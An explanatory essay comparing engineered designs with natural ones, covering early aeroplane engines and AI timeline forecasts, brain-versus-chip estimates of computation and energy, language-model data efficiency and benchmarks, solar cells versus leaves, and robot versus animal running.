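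Langley's engine is an obvious test. Stephen Balzer, a New York car builder, made the original, and Manly then rebuilt it. The rebuilt engine weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio of any engine in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. The Wrights' engine weighed 15 pounds per horsepower, according to *1903 Engine*, which gives 180 pounds for 12 horsepower. Two other sources give lower weights, which both work out to about 12.7 pounds per horsepower. *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications* lists 152 pounds without the magneto, which supplied the spark, and Museums Victoria lists 140 pounds with the flywheel, for a little over 11 horsepower.

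| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Stringfellow's steam engine, 1868 | 16 | 103 |
| Light motors cited by Wilbur Wright, 1901 | 9 | 183 |
| The Wrights' target, 1902 | under 20–25 | over 66–82 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 12.7–15 | 110–130 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 | about 680 |

Langley's engine was therefore five to six times as good as the Wrights'. Its figure may leave out cooling water and accessories, but even if these doubled its weight, the engine would still be more than twice as good. The Aerodrome still fell into the river. Langley's side blamed the launching gear and may well have been right, but the machine had other serious faults, including weak wings, poor control and no safe way to land. In 1914, pilots tested a rebuilt version, eventually with an 80-horsepower engine, and couldn't turn it by more than a few degrees.

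Hiram Maxim had also relied on power. American Ideal's *The Secret of Flight* describes his four-ton steam machine of 1894 as typical of the nineteenth century's faith in mechanical power. The machine rose from its track during a test, but Maxim never turned it into a working aeroplane.

These failures don't refute Kokotajlo, because he claims that more power makes a working design easier to find, not that a good engine is enough. He writes that Leonardo's flying machine would not have worked even with an engine 100 times as powerful. His own example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity, but he later conceded that the low centre of gravity would not keep it stable. Like Langley's machine, it had plenty of power but a problem with control.

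The steam engine that won John Stringfellow a £100 prize in 1868 is stronger evidence against the claim about timing. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* reported that it gave one horsepower for 16 pounds, almost the same ratio as the Wrights' engine. If that ratio counts as level with bird muscle, a forecaster using Kokotajlo's rule should have expected aeroplanes in the early 1870s, three decades too soon. One could discount the engine because it had only a twelfth of the power the Flyer used, and because the Wrights needed one that could run long enough for a useful flight. But a forecaster would have needed to know in advance that total power and running time mattered.

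The Wrights didn't need an outstanding engine either. NASA says they wanted one that produced 8 to 10 horsepower and weighed less than 200 pounds, and built their own because they couldn't buy one. In a 1901 lecture that Hobbs quotes, Wilbur said several builders had already made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, half the weight his plans allowed.

How much power an aeroplane needs depends on the rest of the design. The energy formula for level flight, multiplied by speed, gives the power an engine must supply:

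P = mgv / (η × L/D)

Here v is the airspeed, η is now the share of the engine's output that the propellers turn into useful work, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. An aeroplane with twice the lift-to-drag ratio needs half the power at the same speed. Bird muscle doesn't appear in the formula, and there is no special reason why aeroplanes should become possible just when engines match it. The Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel in 1979 on pedal power from human muscle, which is far below that level. It could do so because it was very light, flew slowly and had efficient wings.

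Engines probably do explain why nobody flew an aeroplane in 1800. Cayley had the right layout, but an engine of that time would have weighed far too much. By the 1890s, light engines were drawing capable people back to the problem. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who advised the Wrights, wrote before they flew that motors were approaching bird muscle in lightness for their power. He expected that once they were light enough, failures would come mainly from a lack of stability. This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because it shows that the comparison with bird muscle was not just hindsight.

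The invention of the aeroplane also shows that the engine was only one of two requirements. The Wrights' work on control and their wind-tunnel measurements explain why they succeeded before Langley, who had the better engine. Whether this work also affected the decade in which people first flew depends on how soon someone else would have done it. Kokotajlo thinks improving engines would eventually have made flight possible without the Wrights, which is plausible. But "eventually" could mean 1908 or 1920, and we can't tell which from the engine data.

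### How much can one case support?

Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence about AI. His data on engines are incomplete, the figure for birds comes from a single species, and many of the data points for steam engines use the weight of a whole locomotive. He would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence that transformative AI (AI with very large effects on the world) could come soon.

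A simple calculation shows roughly how far one case should move us. Suppose we start out thinking that the share of technologies that succeed within a few years of matching nature on the key variable is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Our average estimate is then 50 percent. One confirming case raises it to 67 percent, and ten in a row would raise it to 92 percent. The aeroplane should raise it to less than 67 percent, because forecasters are more likely to hear about a technology that succeeded than about one that matched nature on some important quantity and then stalled.

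Another difficulty is that a forecaster who chooses the wrong key variable can get the date wrong even after measuring it perfectly. Physics explains why power and weight matter for flight. Kokotajlo admits that he has not explained why size and training time should be the key variables for AI, and he leaves both terms vague.

### Does a complex brain need a complex copy?

Kokotajlo's other argument, which doesn't depend on engines or dates, is that evolution would have given the brain important features that took a long time to evolve and that engineers can't reproduce, even if a much simpler machine could do the same work. He is replying to the many people who point to such a feature and conclude that powerful AI must be far away.

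He gives several reasons. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and cause difficulties at birth, so natural selection favours packing more ability into a small brain. Having ten times as long to learn is also hard to evolve, because a longer childhood brings more chances to die. Small refinements evolve more easily, since selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. Some of the brain's complexity may also serve to direct the animal towards survival and reproduction rather than add to its ability. Engineers can often just use a larger machine and more training.

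Bayes' rule shows what this argument claims. Let S be the hypothesis that a large, simple machine would be enough, and C the observation that the brain is complex and efficient. Then

odds of S after seeing C = odds of S before × P(C if S is true) / P(C if S is false)

Kokotajlo argues that we should expect a complex brain whether or not S is true. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and seeing C hardly changes the odds. This seems right for complexity in general, but it only removes an argument against S and gives no reason to think that a large, simple machine would be enough. For that, we would need evidence from machines.

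He also says that a sound objection has to show that powerful AI probably needs the feature in question, and that engineers won't work out how to provide it fairly soon after they have enough size and training time. He thinks a good argument of this kind might be based on the amount of data machines need to learn, though the version he sketched did not persuade him.

Two features of bird flight each fail one of the conditions. Kokotajlo suggests that a sceptic in 1895 could have made a plausible case that aeroplanes would need the energy efficiency of birds, or that they would need birds' control in the air. Energy efficiency turned out to be unnecessary. The Wright Flyer flew even though an albatross, helped by the wind, moves each kilogram at least 20 times as far on the same energy. Control was necessary, but the Wright brothers, who were bicycle makers, solved enough of the problem in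 about four years.

The two features also differ in whether brute force can replace them. A stronger engine makes up for an inefficient wing, but it didn't give Langley or Maxim control. So for any feature of the brain that machines lack, we would want to know whether a larger network with more training makes up for it. If it doesn't, engineers who build a network the size of a brain will still have a separate problem to solve, as Langley did when he had a fine engine but no adequate means of control.

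## How do computers compare with brains?

Computers switch about a million times faster than neurons, their parts make far fewer errors, and people can copy whatever a computer has learned. Brains keep much more memory next to the parts that use it, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that engineers use to train a language model. Which uses less energy for the same computation depends on how much computation a brain performs, and plausible estimates of that differ by a factor of 10,000.

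### Neurons and vacuum tubes

The mathematician John von Neumann compared computers with brains in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in 1948. He treated the neuron and the vacuum tube as the same kind of part, a switch that responds to a small signal with a pulse powered by its own energy supply. He knew this simplified the neuron, which can also give graded responses and works alongside chemical signals in the blood.

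A vacuum tube took up about a billion times the space of a neuron and used about a billion times the power. But it could switch around a million times a second, while a neuron needed roughly a two-hundredth of a second to recover after each pulse. That made the tube 5,000 times as fast, but von Neumann lowered the figure to about 2,000 because tubes in computers rarely worked at full capacity. Since the tube used a billion times the space and power to do somewhat more than a thousand times the work, he called it about a million times less efficient.

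He traced the gap to a single distance, the depth of the space in which a tube's grid controlled the flow of electrons, which was about a millimetre. The matching part of a neuron is its membrane, which he took to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A factor of 1,000 in each of three dimensions gives a factor of a billion in volume. Membranes are about a hundred times thinner than he assumed, so the match between his calculation and the gap is partly luck. The difference in scale was still real. ENIAC, a US Army computer with about 20,000 switching parts, weighed 30 tons, drew 150 kilowatts and could hold only 20 ten-digit numbers.

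Von Neumann concluded that engineers couldn't make their switches much smaller because their materials were worse than nature's. Metal parts that sit too close together can touch, short-circuit and weld together, whereas a damaged membrane usually reseals itself. His explanation was fair for vacuum tubes, but it didn't apply to switches made from solid silicon, which have no empty gap between the parts. In his 1958 book on the same subject, von Neumann included transistors, which needed as little as a tenth of a watt, and the neuron's overall lead fell to a factor of about 10,000. A single AI accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large AI programs, now contains more than 100 billion transistors. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, although a neuron does much more than a transistor.

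### Scaling up from the retina

Counting switches doesn't show how much useful work a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked instead for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already programmed, and chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Its output travels to the brain along about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

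1,000,000 fibres × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would have given a factor of 1,000 and an answer of 10¹².

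The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. In a summary of his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith notes that the retina can anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output might need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But these networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires.

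In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. If his estimate of the brain's computing power is right, he was close on speed. The V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

### How Carlsmith got 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The minimum needed may be lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer.

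He gives most weight to a method that starts from the brain's cells. Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith argues that a model has to reproduce the signals that pass between cells, but can leave out any chemistry inside a cell that doesn't affect those signals. The main calculation is then

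FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

The number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the arithmetic per spike by a factor of 100, so the range spans a factor of 10,000. Better measurements could narrow down the first two, but the arithmetic per spike depends on a judgement about how much detail matters. One FLOP is enough to add a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's total, and the upper estimate of 100 allows for complications. Working out whether each neuron should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, that gives the same range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

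This estimate also has to cover learning, and Carlsmith thinks it plausibly does, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He expects other kinds of signal, such as chemicals that spread between cells and the electric fields around neurons, to add little, because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. He admits that the estimate could be too low, since one very detailed model of a neuron could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. It could also be too high, because many neurons may duplicate each other's work, and a program that did the same job as the brain wouldn't have to imitate them one by one.

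Neuroscientists can't yet settle how computers compare with brains. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith found that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording used standard neuroscience methods to study a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods failed to show how it processed information.

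Carlsmith's other methods somewhat support the range. The program EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify an image, so it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to recognise ten images a second, about as many as a person can. If this task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, the visual cortex has 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, and fully human performance would take 100 times as much computation, then matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls some of these inputs "very made-up".

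Another method estimates the brain's computing power from its internal communication. AI Impacts estimated that spikes cross synapses 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ times a second, and found that top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable step per second in a communication test. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This isn't an independent check, because it also starts from a count of spikes and synapses.

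Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

### Energy per operation

The AI researcher Paul Christiano used figures like these to compare the energy efficiency of a brain and a V100 chip, as part of a wider survey of natural and human designs. He assumed the chip performs 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts and the brain 1,000 trillion on 20 watts. On those assumptions, the chip performs about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule and the brain 5 × 10¹³, so the brain is 300 times as efficient.

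Christiano thought this exaggerated the gap roughly tenfold. His figure for the brain was at the top of the range he considered likely, 100 to 1,000 trillion. The V100 also moves more data per operation, and it was using 16-bit numbers, when 8-bit numbers might better match what the brain does.

Newer chips have narrowed the gap. Nvidia rates its B200 accelerator, announced in 2024, at about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, using up to 1,000 watts. That is 2.25 × 10¹² operations per joule, which cuts the brain's advantage from a factor of 300 to 22. However, this uses the B200's peak rate, while Christiano counted only about half of the V100's peak. Counting half of the B200's peak makes the brain's advantage a factor of 44.

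| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brain's lead over V100 | Brain's lead over B200 at peak | Brain's lead over B200 at half of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10¹⁴ | 30 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 10¹⁵ | 300 | 22 | 44 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3,000 | 220 | 440 |
| 10¹⁷ | 30,000 | 2,200 | 4,400 |

A lead below 1 means the chip is more efficient. At its peak rate, the B200 is as efficient as a brain that performs 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's rating and halves every lead in its columns. So we don't know whether the best chips are already more efficient than brains or still thousands of times less efficient, and most of that uncertainty is about the brain.

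Operations per joule may also be the wrong measure. Carlsmith's figures are for the arithmetic that a computer would need to do the brain's work, and he doesn't claim that the brain itself performs FLOP. The comparison therefore tests the chip on the brain's work. The chip is far more efficient at arithmetic. A person who takes five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand uses about 6,000 joules of brain energy. A B200 can do more than 10¹⁶ operations with the same energy, though on less precise numbers.

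Counting only arithmetic also leaves out the energy needed to move data. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell calculates how much energy a graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that includes the V100) would use to run a network as large as the brain. The network's connection strengths would take up about 10¹⁵ bits, which the chip would have to fetch from memory about 3 centimetres away. Fetching them all once would take almost 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. A brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it, so only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer of them. Engineers can reduce the chip's energy use per task by using each number it fetches for many tasks at once, but a single artificial brain working alone would use the full amount.

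Even a large gap in energy efficiency wouldn't make a human-built mind impractical to run. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, hardware as efficient as a B200 chip running at its peak rate would need about 440 watts for the arithmetic. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about two cents an hour. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it costs $2.20 an hour, though moving data, cooling and buying the chips would add a good deal. Energy use matters much more for an animal, which has to find its own food.

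### The Landauer limit

Some of the brain's energy use is unavoidable if it erases information. Take a bit that may be 0 or 1, and reset it to 0 whatever it was. Two possible states have become one, so the computer's disorder has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered by taking in heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy that this takes:

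E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Carlsmith uses this as a rough upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain. An ideal computer running on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁹ with today's multiplier designs. The limit isn't strict, because a computer could in theory compute a great deal while erasing very few bits.

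Brains are probably far from this limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel gives the example of a simple command to kick a leg. The nerves that carry it use far more energy than the limit requires for so little information. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the long fibre that carries its spikes, so he expects it to be very inefficient by this standard. If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, nearly seven million times the energy needed to erase one bit.

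### Is the brain near its practical limits?

Cannell disagrees, arguing in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limits for a computer of its size. He reaches this conclusion by adding three other energy requirements to Landauer's minimum.

The first is reliability. Erasing a bit takes about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit physicists often use for such small energies. A switch that used so little energy would be wrong almost half the time. At 0.1 eV it would be wrong about 1 percent of the time, and Cannell thinks a fast, reliable switch needs about 1 eV.

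Multiplication also takes energy. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of charged particles. The flow varies at random, so a precise result needs many particles, about 100,000 to match 8-bit numbers. Cannell estimates that each multiplication takes around 6,000 eV, so 10¹⁵ multiplications a second take about 1 watt. He adds up to another watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring. By his figures the brain uses about 10 watts, so its energy efficiency has little room to improve.

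The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), rejects all three additions. A reliable bit needs a larger store of energy, but a machine could in principle recover most of it and lose only Landauer's minimum. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers with less than 0.32 eV. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, because a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires, which have no electrical resistance, already exist.

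The two sides mostly disagree about which kinds of computer to count. At 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, the brain uses about 125,000 eV per operation, which is about 20 times Cannell's minimum and 400,000 times the minimum in the reply. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of every erased bit into heat, and that almost nobody was working on computers that avoid this. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

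With that qualification, his claim is plausible but is no longer about what physics allows. It also depends on how much computation the brain does. If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's lowest figure, it uses about 2,000 times Cannell's minimum energy per operation, and even a conventional computer could be much more efficient.

Cannell concluded that if brains are far from the practical limits, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after machines match the brain, and an AI might speed this up by redesigning its own hardware. If brains are close to the limits, chips would have little room to improve beyond that point. A reader offered a cash reward for checking his argument, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*.

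A limit on energy per operation doesn't limit ability, though. Commenters on the reply pointed out that people, or an AI, could build more chips. Cannell answered that this takes time, since Nvidia couldn't quickly increase its output even tenfold. That is a reason to expect slower growth, but it doesn't make human ability a ceiling, because a data centre can use millions of times the roughly 20 watts that a brain has to run on.

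According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, human axons may be at or near their physical limit, but engineers can use metal wires instead.

### Speed, memory, errors and copying

A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, and its signals travel at up to 100 metres per second. A computer chip runs at around a billion cycles a second, and its signals travel at roughly half the speed of light, so both figures are about a million times the brain's. Cannell thinks that the brain's slowness saves energy. A brain-like machine that used 10 watts at the brain's own speed would need 10 kilowatts to run 1,000 times as fast, and 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast. A data centre can sometimes supply that much power, but an animal can't.

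The brain does better on memory. Moravec estimated that it holds 10¹⁴ bytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. He also noticed that computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction they could carry out in a second, and his estimates of the brain's speed and memory fitted the same rule. AI accelerators have far less memory than the rule predicts, about 1/10,000 as much in the case of a B200. A B200 has a little under 200 billion bytes, so it would take more than 500 of them to hold Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes.

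Cannell estimated in 2022 that one GPU could do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network slowly, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. Storing the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which together could run about 1,000 copies at once. This shortage of memory would affect how people use such machines, because running a thousand similar minds would be much cheaper per mind than running one.

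Computers and nervous systems also deal with errors differently. Von Neumann estimated that a fast computer might perform 10¹² operations on one problem, so the chance of an error per operation had to be well below 1 in 10¹². An excellent telephone relay of his day failed about once in 10⁹ operations. Engineers therefore designed computers to reveal a fault at once so that someone could repair it, while an organism keeps working despite a fault and corrects it later.

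Nerves also encode numbers in a way that makes errors less harmful. A nerve that reports pressure might send 125 pulses a second when the pressure is high and 71 when it is lower. This is wasteful, because a number around a million takes a million pulses to send but only about 20 binary digits to write in a computer. But losing one pulse out of a million hardly matters, while one wrong digit can make the number badly wrong. Engineers have since moved some way towards the brain's approach by running neural networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because small errors in individual values make little difference to the result.

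The computer's clearest advantage is that its learned skills can be copied. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that animals have to learn individually, while people can train a program once on a large machine and copy it onto any number of smaller ones. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an example, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train but only 10¹⁰ to classify an image, so training it took as much computation as classifying a billion images. Copies of the trained classifier don't have to repeat that training, whereas a skilled surgeon's student has to spend years learning the same skills.

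### Learning from words

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta reported training its language model Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as the child hears.

The gap in computation is much smaller. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Forecasters use biological quantities like this, called biological anchors, to estimate what a machine will need. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, or 38 times as much as the brain uses in 30 years. Carlsmith's full range for the brain gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period, so the model may have used less computation than a person does. The model compares poorly with a person mainly in how much it learned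 from each word.

Since 2023, researchers have tried to close this gap in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The organisers reported that the winning entries in the first round outscored some models trained on trillions of words. In the 2024 round, the best design combined two common training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. Entries that used more computation in training tended to do better.

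These results suggest that much of the gap comes from how engineers have chosen to train models. Text has been plentiful, so they had little reason to use less of it. But the competition tests specific skills, such as recognising correct grammar and answering questions, so high scores don't show that a model can do everything a 13-year-old can do with language.

The comparison also leaves out what children learn from seeing and touching the things that people talk about, and from the responses they get when they speak. But pictures haven't yet helped the machines much. In the 2024 round, no entry in the category that combined images with text beat the organisers' baseline models.

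Children may also start with an advantage from evolution. But as Moravec noted, the human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify 100 trillion synapses one by one, so what a child inherits must be mostly general rules for growing and learning. A short set of rules can still be very valuable, so the size of the genome doesn't show how much evolution contributed.

### What machines can do now

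The best AI systems now do many things that once required a human brain, despite learning much less from each word than people do. One of the hardest tests of learning on the spot is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that OpenAI's model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The best model had scored about 0.5 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

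Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the difference suggests that part of Astra's remaining weakness was in keeping track of what it had already seen. Neither score is evidence about whether Astra has a mind.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put this 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. METR says it can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours with its current tasks.

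A worker who fails half the time is of limited use, so METR also reports horizons at 80 percent reliability, which are much shorter. Its first measurement of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025 gave 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. We can compare this with what would happen if a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length t would then be

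P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50 percent horizon. P is 0.8 when t is about 0.32h, so Opus 4.5 should have had an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. The real figure was less than a third of that. The model failed on short tasks more often than a steady rate of mistakes would predict, which suggests that some of them were hard for reasons other than their length.

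## How do other human designs compare, from solar cells to running robots?

Solar cells turn more of the sunlight they receive into usable energy than leaves do, and carbon fibre is stronger for its weight than bone. In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres faster than any person ever has, though it then crashed into a barrier. Computer-designed enzymes now match typical natural ones but fall far short of the best. No machine can yet build a complete copy of itself from simple chemicals, as every bacterium does.

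### Leaves and solar cells

A solar panel's advertised efficiency is the share of the power in bright sunlight that it converts to electricity. For a crop, researchers usually divide the energy in a year's harvest by all the sunlight that fell on the field that year, including months when little was growing. The crop's figure also counts only the energy the plant has stored, after subtracting what it used for its own upkeep, whereas a panel's electricity is lost unless something uses or stores it immediately.

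Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, made the comparison fairer by requiring the panel to make a fuel too. In their version, its electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. This takes 1.23 electronvolts per electron, almost the same as the 1.24 that a plant needs to turn carbon dioxide and water into carbohydrate. For a typical silicon panel of the time, the calculation was

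0.18 (panel) × 0.95 (average over a year) × 0.8 (water splitting) ≈ 0.14

If the panels' voltage doesn't suit the equipment that splits the water, efficiency could fall to 10 or 11 percent. Crops typically store no more than 1 percent of a year's sunlight, and algae in tanks about 3 percent.

Plants lose much of the energy in sunlight because their pigments absorb only visible light, which carries about half of it. Photosynthesis also uses two light-absorbing stages in series that compete for the same colours, which cuts the efficiency nearly in half. Blankenship and colleagues put the theoretical maximum for making glucose at about 12 percent. Known losses reduce this to 4.6 percent for plants such as wheat and rice, and 6 percent for maize and sugar cane, which capture carbon dioxide better. When growing fastest, crops reach about three quarters of these lower limits.

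Engineers avoid the competition between stages in tandem solar cells, which stack two materials that absorb different colours. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reported an efficiency of 34.85 percent for a small laboratory tandem cell, above the limit of roughly 32 percent that Blankenship and colleagues give for a cell with one absorbing material. Good commercial panels now reach 22 to 24 percent. For a 23 percent panel, the same calculation gives 17 percent, or 12 to 14 percent after the voltage losses.

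The comparison still gives the panel an unfair advantage, because making hydrogen requires no carbon. A plant also has to collect carbon dioxide from air, which contains only about 0.04 percent of it, and build it into sugar or wood. A panel that also had to do this would be less efficient.

Plants recover the energy used to build them much faster than solar panels do. Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, estimates that a rooftop system in Europe takes around a year to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. Panels last for 25 years or more, so they generate many times that amount over their lifetime. But duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in about two days under ideal conditions. In that time it captures the energy needed for a second plant and also builds that plant.

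### Why animals outran robots

Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, wrote that animals were faster than robots at every size, and further ahead on rough ground. To find out whether animals simply have better parts, they compared the power supply, frame, actuators (muscles or motors), sensors and control systems of the two. These are some of the figures from Burden (2024), in *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots*:

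| Part | Measure | Animals | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy store | Energy delivered (kWh/kg) | Fat: 6.7 | Petrol: 2.7; battery: 0.2 |
| Power supply | Power delivered (kW/kg) | 1.2 | Petrol engine: 0.2; battery: 10.9 |
| Actuators | Power (W/kg) | 50–350 | Electric motors: 1,000–10,000 |
| Actuators | Peak torque (N·m/kg) | 6–133 | Electric motors: 14–164 |
| Strain sensors | Smallest strain detected | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
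| Control | Number of neurons | 10⁶ to 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ to 10⁶ |

Animals have the advantage in stored energy and in the number of neurons and sensors. A person has about 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 stretch receptors, while most robots have a handful of sensors. The row for neurons is less informative than it seems, because the robot figures are for chips that imitate nerve cells, and most robots use ordinary processors.

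Fat's large lead depends on where the energy is measured. The figure for fat measures the energy that reaches ATP, the molecule that powers muscle, while the figure for petrol measures the movement produced after engine losses. If muscle turns about a quarter of the energy in fat into work, a kilogram of fat tissue yields roughly 2.4 kilowatt-hours of movement, slightly less than petrol but more than ten times as much as a battery.

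Burden and colleagues concluded that engineered parts mostly match or beat natural ones, and that animals outperform robots because their parts work better together. They support this with a thought experiment about a cyborg that burns fat, stands on carbon-fibre legs and has the best available version of every other part. They didn't test the idea, but they suspect that even in a simulation, with unbreakable legs and almost unlimited computing power, such a runner would be less agile and robust than a real animal.

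They do explain why combining parts is hard. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness to design towards. Improving one part can make another worse, and feedback between parts can produce behaviour nobody would predict from the parts alone. There are also too many possible combinations to try them all.

Burden and colleagues argue by elimination, so their conclusion depends on having measured everything important about the parts. Power per kilogram doesn't reflect muscle's ability to take almost any shape, spread its weight around the body and keep working when some fibres fail. They mention these advantages but leave them out of the scores. Some of what they attribute to integration may therefore come from differences in the parts.

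### The robot sprinters of 2026

Robots have since become much faster. Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, set a record of 24.73 seconds for 100 metres in 2022. Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from a research centre in Beijing, won the 100 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in 2025 in 21.50 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that it ran 8.64 seconds at the second Games in August 2026, compared with Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Tiangong Ultra also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record, according to AFP's *Humanoids break records at Beijing Robot Games* (2026).

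Robots improved even more over a much longer distance. Lightning, a robot made by the phone company Honor, ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026. The human record is about 57 minutes. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) gives the winning robot's time a year earlier as 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

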